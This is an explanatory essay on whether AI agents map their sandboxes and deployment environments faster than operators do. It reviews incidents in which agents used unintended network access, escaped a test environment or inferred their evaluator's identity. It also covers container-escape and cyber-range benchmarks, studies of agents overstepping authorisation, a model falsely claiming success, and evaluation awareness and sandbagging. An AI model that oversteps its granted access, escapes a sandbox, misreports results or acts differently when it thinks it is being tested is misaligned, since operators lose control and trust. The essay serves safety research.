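# Do AI agents discover their deployment environment faster than operators can map it?

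## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran on its Claude models in 2026, the instructions said that the practice environment had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the connection was open, and the models found and used it. Neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the environment knew this until Anthropic searched its old logs.

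An AI agent that can run commands learns about its environment by working in it. Its operator, meaning the organisation or person who sets it up and is responsible for what it can access, learns about the same environment through audits, documentation and log reviews, and sometimes by accident. The case raises the question of which of them learns faster, and whether the operator finds out about undocumented parts of the environment before the agent uses them.

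### Agents and their surroundings

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, emphasize that agents decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". The model only produces text. Software around it, usually called a harness, finds any tool request in that text, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. The agent in *AcademiClaw* (2026), a collection of test tasks set by students, has a typical set of tools for reading and editing files, running commands, searching the web and controlling a browser. It continues until it judges the task complete or time runs out.

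An agent explores as part of its loop. If it has to fix a program, for example, it doesn't know at first where the program keeps its settings, so it lists folders and opens files, and learns a little more about the machine from each result.

An agent's deployment environment is everything it can read, run or contact while it works. Permissions, credentials, network topology and privilege escalation all affect how large that environment is. A permission lets an account do something, such as read a file or delete a database. A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity and carries permissions, so in many systems anyone who has the credential can use its permissions. Network topology is the layout of connections between machines, including which can send traffic to which others. Privilege escalation means gaining more permissions on a system than its owner granted.

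A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Many sandboxes are containers, which are lightweight because they share the core of the host machine's operating system instead of running their own. *SeClaw* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, is designed to give every run a fresh container that holds only the files, tools and settings its task specifies, and to destroy the container afterwards so that nothing carries over. As with the Anthropic tests, the design doesn't guarantee that this happens in practice.

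### Granted access and reachable access

Granted access is what the operator intended the agent to be able to do, while reachable access is what it can actually do, including through leftover credentials, misconfigurations and connected services.

Security researchers made a similar distinction long before language models. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro separate permission, what a program may do to objects it can access directly, from authority, every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file although no rule gives him permission, and an audit of his permissions would not reveal this.

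Systems routinely give programs more authority than they need. An ordinary program that copies one file to another runs with the full authority of the person who started it, so it could open any file that person can open. An agent started from a developer's account likewise has the developer's full authority, but unlike the copying program, it may look for a way around an obstacle.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, traces excess access to misconfigurations, overly broad entitlements and roles that an agent inherits by accident. One of its examples is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. It also describes the "confused deputy", where someone with few permissions gets a trusted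 agent to do what they could not do themselves, as Bob did with Alice.

The gap can widen over time. *CreepScope* (2026) measures whether an action stays reachable after the agent's legitimate use of it has ended. It is also unclear how an operator should set the right permissions at the outset. Booth and colleagues put to the public the open question of how to set "least privilege", the smallest set of permissions the job requires, when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage.

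Agents can also confuse the two kinds of access. Anthropic later concluded that a model in one of its tests had mistaken a real company for a legitimate target partly because the model could reach it.

### The question as three sets

Let R be the set of everything the agent can reach. Let D(t) be the part of R the agent has discovered by time t. Let M(t) be the part the operator has recorded by time t in its inventory, the written record of what the agent can reach. The worry is D(t) \ M(t), everything the agent has discovered that the operator has not recorded.

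Suppose a company sets an agent to repair a failing test in its billing program, and R has five members.

| Member of R | Granted? | Agent discovers it | Operator records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Yes | At the start | At the start |
| Test database | Yes | At the start | At the start |
| Server for downloading software packages | Yes | Never | At the start |
| Old cloud-storage credential in a settings file | No | Minute 10 | Day 9 |
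| Network path to the payroll server | No | Never | Day 3 |

At minute 10 the agent and the operator each have three items, and D(t) \ M(t) has one member, the old credential. On day 3 a routine network audit adds the payroll path to the operator's inventory, which now has four items to the agent's three but still lacks the credential. Comparing totals would put the operator ahead on day 3, even though the operator doesn't record the credential, the one item that matters, until day 9.

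In real environments, R changes as staff add services and forget keys. D(t) is visible only through logs, so the logs have to be complete. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needed two logging channels because some agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files bypass the command line.

An operator can take a shortcut in the kind of system Miller and Shapiro analyse. All access there derives from earlier access, so the operator can trace outward from the agent's starting point and get a reliable "no" or "maybe" for each item. An inventory of maybes will be longer than R, but it still covers D(t). However, the tracing follows only the access that the system's rules allow. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and went on to reach the AI platform Hugging Face, a route that no list of permissions would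 have shown.

### One path against all of them

An operator who relies on an inventory has to list every path, because an agent needs only one usable path. Even a nearly complete inventory can still miss something the agent finds. Suppose the inventory covers 90% of R and the agent comes across ten items, each equally likely to be listed. The chance that all ten are listed is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so about two times in three the agent has found at least one unlisted item.

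The classic version of this argument concerns software bugs. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender with 10 million hours a year finds thousands, and has probably still missed that one. (Anderson puts the defender's haul at 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that it includes the attacker's. The stated inputs actually give 10,000 and about 1%, which makes the point stronger.)

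It is less clear how much of this applies to agents. Anderson's attacker and defender both search by testing, while an operator can also read its own configuration and ask its cloud provider for a list of active keys. On the other hand, an agent's search isn't random. When a task is blocked, the agent looks for whatever might unblock it, and a forgotten credential may well be in a file the agent had to open anyway. One of Anderson's solutions does apply, which is to make the critical part of the system small enough to check completely. For an operator, that means shrinking R, which may be easier than speeding up M(t).

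Some security practitioners reject the asymmetry, or at least the pessimism about it. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argued that a defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding, and that intruders are more likely to be noticed as they touch more systems. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, likewise argues that monitoring forces attackers to be perfect, because a single mistake can give them away.

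This reply works for stopping an intruder, since an operator who watches closely can halt an agent while knowing very little about what else it could have reached. But it depends entirely on visibility, which Bejtlich concedes is often outside the security team's control. Operators have particular reasons to doubt their visibility into agents. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can outpace human monitoring and that their tools may operate outside the monitored boundary. Audit logs can also look legitimate when someone misuses a trusted agent.

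### What detection delay can and cannot measure

Detection delay is the time between an agent using some access and its operator noticing. Readers can often calculate it from the dates in an incident report, but hardly anyone publishes the history of an inventory. Readers may therefore mistake detection delay for mapping speed.

In the billing program example, suppose the agent uses the old credential at minute 40, and an alert about odd storage traffic leads the operator to it on day 9. The detection delay is just under nine days. It doesn't depend on the ten minutes the agent took to find the credential, or on the payroll path, which the operator mapped on day 3 and the agent never touched. If the agent had read the credential but not used it, there would be no delay to measure, even though D(t) \ M(t) would have had the same member from minute 10.

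Operators can also be slow to notice what agents do when they already know what access the agents have. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that this differs from Anthropic's own incidents. Because AISI knew about the access from the start, any delay in noticing how the agents used it reflects how closely someone was watching.

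### Why an agent is looking

Some exploration happens because the operator requests it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent that was prompted to find out as much as it could about how and why it had been deployed. Other exploration is necessary for the task, since an agent can't repair a program without opening its files. A third kind falls outside the task's scope, as when an agent asked to tidy a folder reads through its owner's command history.

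Qu and colleagues give overstepping a testable definition. Let A be the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or by implication. An action is "overeager" if it lies outside A and either changes something or reads from a list of sensitive places fixed in advance, such as the folder that holds login keys. Under this definition, an agent could list fifty folders it had no reason to see without being overeager, as long as it avoided the sensitive ones. D(t) would still grow, so rates of overeager behaviour understate unneeded discovery.

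Sometimes there is also no border between searching that the task needs and searching that is out of scope. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, so searching is the whole job. If the prompt doesn't limit where the agent may search, as in the Anthropic tests, no written rule puts any search out of scope.

### Being able to explore and tending to

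An agent may be able to break out of a container but never try, or it may try and fail. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues in general for measuring ability and propensity, or tendency, separately. In one of its examples, a system with strong communication skills may do badly at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate.

*ScopeBench* (2026) helps to distinguish whether an agent can cross a boundary from whether it will do so when told not to. Each of its 30 web-security tasks places the flag behind a boundary, and agents attempt the task both with and without a statement that forbids crossing it.

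Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, left the forbidden action technically possible in all 286 of their tasks, because being able to delete a file does not mean having permission to delete it. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.1% against 19.3%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% against 21.6%), though this is a correlation and cautious agents may ask more. All the tasks are based on 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone too far, so the 19.2% rate applies to situations that invite overstepping and is probably a poor guide to how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

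Tendency also depends on the prompt and the harness, not just the model, so operators control a good part of it. Qu and colleagues found that deleting an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised the overeager rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1% on matched scenarios. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across harnesses, and was lowest in a harness that asks before continuing.

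Capability tests, and experiments in which agents are told to explore, show how large D(t) could become and sometimes how quickly. Logs from ordinary training and testing tasks are better evidence of how far it grows when nobody asks the agent to explore. Incident reports reflect both what agents can do and what they tend to do, and often allow an estimate of detection delay, but they cover only cases that somebody eventually noticed. The main evidence for M(t) is surveys of operators and reports from companies that use agents, which rely largely on operators' own accounts of what they know.

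## What an agent learned when told to explore its sandbox

AISI published its experiment with the open-source agent OpenClaw on 20 April 2026. Its staff ran the agent in a sandbox on AISI's own systems and told it to investigate its deployment, including why it had been deployed. After each round, they tried to conceal what the agent had found.

### The agent and its sandbox

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a program on the computer receives each message, adds the chat history and a list of permitted tools, and passes all of this to a language model. The agent can write code and run programs. It is also very popular, with 366,200 stars (marks of approval that programmers leave on shared code) according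 to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

AISI ran its copy in a container instead of on a laptop. It blocked all outside network access except through internal proxies, which relayed the agent's requests to language models. AISI couldn't close those because the agent needs a model to choose its next step. Pignati (2026), in *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping*, adds that the agent could read any file inside the container. The security company NeuralTrust published Pignati's account the day after AISI's post.

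The post doesn't name the language model behind OpenClaw. The choice of model could greatly affect the result, since OpenClaw is only a harness and the skill in reading clues comes mostly from the model. The post also doesn't give the number or length of the rounds, but Pignati describes three kinds of technique, each followed by a countermeasure, so there were probably at least three rounds. The full technical discussion is left to an accompanying paper.

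### The traces that gave AISI away

The agent identified AISI from domain names, the readable addresses of machines on a network. It found these names in the container's network configuration and in certificates, the electronic documents servers use to prove their identity.

The agent worked out an employee's full name from a username in the container's network settings. Pignati explains that the platform names each person's workspace after their username. This makes it easy for administrators of a shared system to tell whose workspace is whose.

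Hardware identifiers and system version strings revealed the cloud provider and the specific hardware. Machines normally have these labels, and ordinary software routinely reads them.

The agent worked out from its own configuration files how AISI routes and authenticates requests to language models. Pignati adds that it also found credentials there, but it is unclear how far it got. He or she describes the agent decoding the keys themselves in one passage and references to where AISI stored them in another. Either way, the keys were short-lived and had narrow permissions.

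The agent's biggest find came from a single request to a model service, which returned the names of over a thousand fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). The agent used these descriptive names to put together a chronology of AISI's research, which AISI calls accurate. According to Pignati, the chronology ran from early experiments with ciphers and hidden messages to later work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

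Pignati points out that the agent exploited no software flaw and never left its container. The result is therefore separate from container escape, which AISI measures with its own benchmark.

Most of these discoveries are also hard to capture in an inventory. AISI presumably knew that the container had a network settings file, and it had deliberately let the agent call the model services, but it hadn't accounted for how much a reader could infer from them. An operator could list every member of R and still not know that one of them contained an employee's name. Listing the readable files is fairly easy, but listing everything a reader could work out from them is much harder, because that depends on what the reader already knows and which other files it has read.

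### After each round of hardening

AISI changed the sandbox after every round, and the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. At one point, AISI gave the agent dummy keys and stand-in addresses so that its settings would no longer reveal who was running it, but the agent identified AISI again from another source.

Like Anderson's attacker, the agent needed to find only one place that AISI had missed. Pignati reports two further restrictions, one on the agent's connections and one on what it could request from the model services. The account ends with the second and doesn't say whether the agent got around it, so AISI may eventually have closed every route.

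### How far this answers the question

Evidence about agents usually covers only one side of the comparison, but here we can roughly infer what AISI had thought to hide from its countermeasures, and what it had missed from the agent's findings. AISI was also about as well prepared as operators get, since it tests agents professionally and was trying to conceal things from this one. A company that had never considered the problem would probably leave more traces.

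The later rounds are better evidence than the first. AISI may well have expected leaks in the first round, since the experiment was meant to find them, and some of the traces may not have surprised anybody. By the time AISI added the dummy keys, its staff knew that the organisation's name was leaking and had tried to stop it, but the agent still found a trace they had overlooked.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about speed, because nobody timed a person doing the same job. An engineer with the platform's source code might have spotted the username rule in minutes if asked to list everything that could identify staff. It's also hard to treat the rounds as a race, because AISI learned about its leaks from the agent. The agent came first in each round partly because AISI was waiting for its findings.

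That arrangement also overstates how well an operator would keep up with an agent doing ordinary work. AISI asked the agent to report its discoveries, so M(t) caught up with D(t) at the end of each round. An agent that came across the same username while fixing a program would have no particular reason to mention it, and the operator's inventory would not change.

Because AISI asked the agent to explore, the experiment can't show how much of this an agent would do during an ordinary task. It also involved only one agent on one platform. The post lists what the agent got right but doesn't count its wrong guesses or the traces it missed. Five correct conclusions would be much less useful to an attacker, and much less worrying to an operator, if they were mixed with fifty confident errors.

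### Similar studies in 2026

The closest thing to a follow-up is AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from July 2026. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the research platform, a separate working version with no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to gain permissions, credentials or other researchers' data.

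The agents found a flaw in how the platform separated its users, which would have let one user impersonate another. AISI hadn't known about the flaw, which also affected the live platform. Exploiting it took five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but they thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find the flaw. One model found it for under £150 in usage fees.

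This is in one respect stronger evidence than the OpenClaw experiment for comparing agent and operator, because the agent found access that it could use, and routine review is one of the main ways an operator's inventory grows. But AISI reports what the discovery cost and not how long it took. The engineers' remark about routine review is also a judgement made after the fact, and no reviewer searched for the flaw independently.

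In the same study, staff asked a coding agent for a security review of the platform's source code to test how much an operator gains from being able to read its own configuration. The review produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and some described deliberate design choices by AISI. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time even though it was the easiest to start. An operator can apparently get a long list of possible problems quickly, but then has to wait for a few busy engineers to confirm which are real.

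AISI also checked whether its defences detected the search. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on credentials. Most of what OpenClaw did in April was less conspicuous, and reading local files would presumably be even harder to detect.

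*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) covers more agents. It tested six related agents, running on several models, with 205 test cases. Two of its 13 attack categories are reconnaissance, one of the target and the other of the internal network. Because the cases simulate an adversary, they measure what agents find when somebody wants them to look, as AISI's experiment does.

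Hardening worked better in a test of OpenClaw summarized on daily.dev, a site that collects articles for programmers. The agent ran on a model that no longer refused requests, and the testers sent it 91 adversarial prompts at each of three levels of hardening. Attempts to extract credentials succeeded between 50% and 67% of the time before the testers isolated the sandbox, and never succeeded afterwards. Restricting network traffic cut the success rate of one kind of privilege escalation from 40% to zero, but attacks that planted material in the agent's memory succeeded at every level.

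This is consistent with AISI's experience. An operator can block access to the few places that hold a credential, but an organisation's name appears wherever someone has typed it. The testers also used a prepared set of prompts, whereas AISI's agent was free to try another approach when one was blocked. Hardening will probably protect particular secrets better than it protects an operator's identity.

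### Hiding a test from the agent

OpenClaw also concluded that it was inside a sandboxed evaluation. AISI attributes this to the nature of the deployment and to what the agent already knew about AISI's work. Once the agent had the organisation's name, it had a better clue to the purpose of the deployment than an unknown company's name would have given it.

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well or deliberately underperform, and either could ruin the test. AISI's post doesn't report that OpenClaw did either.

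AISI warns that removing anything that could identify the operator or the purpose may not work, because an empty environment can itself signal a test. Computers in real use accumulate old files, odd names and half-finished projects. An evaluator therefore wants the sandbox to contain the kind of clutter that identified AISI, but without the revealing information.

*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to one that malware analysts have had for decades. Analysts run a suspicious program in a sandbox to see what it does, so malware authors make their programs check for signs of a sandbox and crash or behave harmlessly if they find any. As analysts have made their sandboxes more realistic, the checks have become more subtle.

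Aonzo and colleagues argue that an agent could plausibly do something similar if it works over many steps, can probe its surroundings with tools, and is under some pressure to appear safe. OpenClaw met the first two conditions at AISI, but the experiment wasn't designed to test the third. Aonzo and colleagues don't claim that agents are malware, and they describe the evidence so far as preliminary. But their argument doesn't require an agent to have a hidden goal, because a test also becomes unrepresentative if training happens to reward a model for behaving differently when it sees signs of a test.

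A model can also recognise a test without exploring its sandbox, and cleaning up the file system would not prevent this. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who had worked with OpenAI on its o3 model described signs of evaluation awareness in models' written reasoning. The rate of these signs rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run. In the talk's examples, the models speculate about scoring and about whether the conversation is secretly an evaluation.

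The alternative to removing detail is to add it. In November 2025 AISI described a tool that simulates realistic deployments. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and examined whether the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, report that a test environment can look contrived in many ways, so realism takes work.

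Aonzo and colleagues suggest running the same task in several versions of the environment and reporting the worst result, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one version fooling the agent. They also recommend treating an agent's probing of its environment as a warning sign. That will be hard to apply, because agents also explore during ordinary work, and the logs may look much the same whatever the reason for exploring.

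This dilemma mostly affects evaluators. A company that gives an agent real work has no test to disguise, so it can remove whatever the agent doesn't need for the job, such as usernames, descriptive project names and extra settings, without making the agent's behaviour less representative.

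## Tests of container escape, privilege escalation and network intrusion

AISI's container-escape benchmark measures whether an agent can get out of its container, which OpenClaw never did. AISI's simulated company networks show how far agents get when they attack a whole organisation. Several of these tests include an estimate of how long a skilled person would need for the same job, which the OpenClaw experiment lacked. The estimates are for an attacker rather than an operator making an inventory, so they are only indirect evidence about which side learns faster.

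### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 capture-the-flag exercises, in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026). Each exercise puts an agent in a container with a deliberate weakness. The flag is in a file on the host machine, so the agent must escape the container to read it.

The host is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This outer layer has no known weaknesses. An agent that escapes the container therefore lands in a second sandbox instead of on the testers' real machines.

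The scenarios cover three layers of software. Four concern orchestration, which starts and manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime, which creates and runs each container, and most of these involve careless settings. The remaining six concern the kernel, the shared core of the host's operating system. Most of these use published flaws that an unpatched machine would still have.

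The agent gets a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container, but no search tool. It learns from its instructions that it is in a container and that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness to look for. Nobody monitors the agent or penalises it for actions that are easy to detect.

A program scores each attempt by checking whether the agent's submitted text exactly matches the flag, so an agent gets no credit for coming close or for claiming success. This matters for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts.

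A security expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5 and estimated how long a specialist in container escapes would take. Two more experts rated the scenarios independently. No two of the three differed by more than two levels on any scenario, but each pair gave the same rating on only 9 to 11 of the 18. The time estimates assume that the specialist knows the goal is to escape, can look things up and takes a fairly direct route.

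### Success by model and difficulty

Each model had five attempts at each scenario. The first nine models, all from 2025, could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Marchand and colleagues later added newer models with a limit of 100 million. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for ten of the models, with the estimated human times in the headings.

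| Model | Token limit | Level 1 (under 10 min) | Level 2 (10–30 min) | Level 3 (30 min–2 h) | Level 4 (30 min–1 h) | Level 5 (1–2 h) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 2.5M | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5M | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5M | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5M | 100 | 100 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5M | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
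| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5M | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100M | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100M | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100M | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100M | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

The larger models reliably found misconfigurations such as a container with nearly all of the host's privileges, an exposed control channel for the container software, and a host folder that the container can write to. Each level had about 15 attempts, so a perfect score could reflect a true success rate as low as about 80%, which is still high. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, such mistakes easily arise in developer tools and fast-moving agent prototypes, where many agents run.

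The 2025 models were much less reliable when they had to use a published flaw in the runtime or the kernel. Using such a flaw often requires adapting or writing a program and completing several steps correctly in order. Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 100% at level 2 to 17% at level 3, and the smaller models' rates fell to almost zero.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 scenarios at least once. Marchand and colleagues compare this 100% with Opus 4.5's success in 56% of attempts (elsewhere they give 49% and 52%) and conclude that capability rose sharply within months. But these are different measures, since a model can solve a scenario at least once while failing four attempts out of five. Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 scenarios at least once. Mythos Preview was also allowed 40 times as many tokens.

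The larger budget can't explain the whole difference, because three other new models also had it and succeeded in only 64% to 68% of attempts. So Mythos Preview was probably a large step up, though a smaller one than the gap between 56% and 100% suggests. Stronger models have since appeared, including two from OpenAI that have beaten a much harder AISI test.

Estimates of how long a person would need were a poor guide to what agents find hard. Experts thought the two level 4 scenarios would take up to an hour and the three level 5 scenarios up to two hours, but every new model did better at level 5. Two scenarios at level 4 are too few to conclude much. Still, an operator can't assume that a weakness is safe from an agent just because a person would need a long time to exploit it.

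All these percentages come from containers deliberately left with a way out, so they don't show how often an agent could escape from a well-configured, fully patched one. The benchmark also tests only known flaws, which gives it a fixed target but excludes the kind of route OpenAI's models took out of their test environment in July.

### Cost, persistence and speed

Many of the original attempts cost about a dollar. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. This is an average over many scenarios, and Marchand and colleagues warn that a particular weakness may suddenly become exploitable at a certain budget, with no sign of this at lower budgets.

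Low success rates are also less reassuring when attempts are cheap. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, which would cost about $10 at the original prices. An operator therefore learns fairly little from seeing an agent fail one test.

In the longer runs, agents sometimes crashed the sandbox while trying to break out and could then do nothing more. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in about half to two thirds of the other new models' failures. On a real system, a crash would probably attract attention, so an agent that can retry freely in a test might get only one or two attempts in practice.

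The most useful part of the paper for comparing agents with operators is an experiment in which Marchand and colleagues reran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 and told them which weakness to look for. When the agents had used fewer than 100,000 tokens, this hint greatly increased their success, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main obstacle early on. With more tokens, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5's.

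The gap between the two conditions gives some idea of how much of an agent's work goes into discovery (the growth of D(t)) and how much into using what it finds. It also points to a practical hazard, since an operator's list of known weaknesses will work as a hint if it is stored where the agent can read it.

Most successful attempts took fewer than 25 messages, although some took over 100. It's harder to say how many minutes an attempt takes, because clock time depends partly on the company serving the model. GPT-5.4 Pro averaged about 509 minutes per attempt, largely because of errors in OpenAI's service.

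An operator should easily find the misconfigurations before an agent does. Reading a container's settings should take less than the ten minutes the experts allowed for exploiting them, and the operator can do it before the agent starts. The hard part is knowing what to check. Marchand and colleagues cite a survey that lists more than 200 weaknesses across container software.

### Credentials left behind and credentials planted

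The team that built SandboxEscapeBench overlooked some access of its own. During development, models found four ways out that nobody had intended.

Two of these used the virtual machine's default login credentials, which came from the software that set it up. Those credentials are publicly documented, and the team had not disabled or replaced them. The other two used published kernel flaws other than the one the scenario was supposed to test. The team discovered this by reading transcripts of successful escapes and checking whether the agent had taken the intended route.

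This is better evidence than the success rates on whether agents discover their environment faster than operators map it. The operators here were specialists who were building machines for agents to attack and had written a working solution for each scenario, yet the default credentials were in D(t) \ M(t) until somebody read a transcript. A team less interested in how its agent had succeeded might have recorded the success without reading the transcript.

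One model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the default key in training. Agents learn about many factory settings and common mistakes this way, so an agent may only need to check whether the operator has made one of those mistakes, rather than discover everything on the machine itself.

Testers can also deliberately leave access for an agent to find. In one of the benchmark's orchestration scenarios, the container holds a service account (an identity for software rather than a person) with far more permissions than it should have. The experts thought a specialist would need about ten minutes to exploit it. Eight models succeeded in all five attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 never did.

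In that scenario the planted account is the intended way out, so any agent that searches seriously will try it. A tester could learn about ordinary behaviour by leaving a credential beside a task that doesn't need it and recording whether the agent reads it, uses it or mentions it to anyone. Security teams already plant decoy credentials, known as honeytokens, to catch intruders. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so any use raises an alarm and is detected very quickly.

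### Privilege escalation on Linux and in the cloud

One kernel scenario in SandboxEscapeBench tests privilege escalation on Linux. The agent starts as an ordinary user and must gain administrator rights as part of the escape. The experts estimated that this would take a specialist one to two hours. Among the 2025 models, only Opus 4.5 succeeded, in two of five attempts. Of the four newer models in the table, Opus 4.6 succeeded in four of five attempts and the other three succeeded every time. A difficult escalation became nearly routine from one year's models to the next, although this is only one scenario and the newer models again had the larger budget.

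AISI's July 2026 search for flaws in its own cloud research platform is a case study, not a benchmark. An autonomous agent and a researcher steering a model by hand found the same flaw. According to AISI, every model it tried found something worth fixing, and the project cost less than £1,000 in model fees.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) scores models on attacks against a real network. The US consultancy divides an attack into seven stages, including obtaining credentials, escalating privileges and moving to other machines. The results cover 18 models, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Anthropic's Mythos came first and worked out its own route to higher privileges instead of following a script. Three other models gained full control of the domain, the group of machines and accounts under one administration. Only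 Mythos succeeded in a harder version where the agent began without credentials.

Booz Allen then gave a low-ranked model, Claude Sonnet 5, a harness made for attacks. Sonnet 5 had scored 13 points, 67 fewer than Mythos, but with the harness it rivalled Mythos. An addendum to the index revises some of the rankings, so the exact positions matter less than the effect of the harness. An operator who gives an agent better tools for keeping track of a long task may greatly increase what it can reach without changing its permissions.

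Booz Allen sells cyber services and urges the United States to invest in them, so the dramatic name of its Cyber Weapon Index warrants some caution. But the result fits the general pattern in SandboxEscapeBench, where changes in budget and hints also greatly changed the same model's scores.

### The Last Ones

Breaking out of a container or gaining permissions on one machine is only part of an attack on an organisation. An intruder usually also has to find other machines, collect credentials and work out which accounts give access to which systems. AISI tests this with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that an agent has to get through by itself.

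The first of the two important ranges is The Last Ones, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes as a 32-step attack that runs from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

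A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It also cleared AISI's other early range, which centres on industrial control systems. The first version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that range's network, so AISI learned little from its failure about how well it could attack industrial systems.

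The longest human time estimate in any of these tests, twenty hours, is for one known route through a network that AISI deliberately made weak. It doesn't measure how long a company would need to find every such route in its own network. AISI's test network also had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

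### Zero Energy

AISI's next important range, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models got through it in every completed run.

AISI's cyber range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate areas for corporate, management and research systems, with protections that include endpoint security software and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agent started on its own machine with a network connection but no login credentials, and was given only its objective, which was to gain administrative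 control of the research area.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

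At the median pace, an agent that started at six in the evening would have control before half past nine the next morning. Many companies have no one watching their systems overnight.

AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the protected services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges. An operator who has checked for every known technique may therefore still face one that the agent has just worked out.

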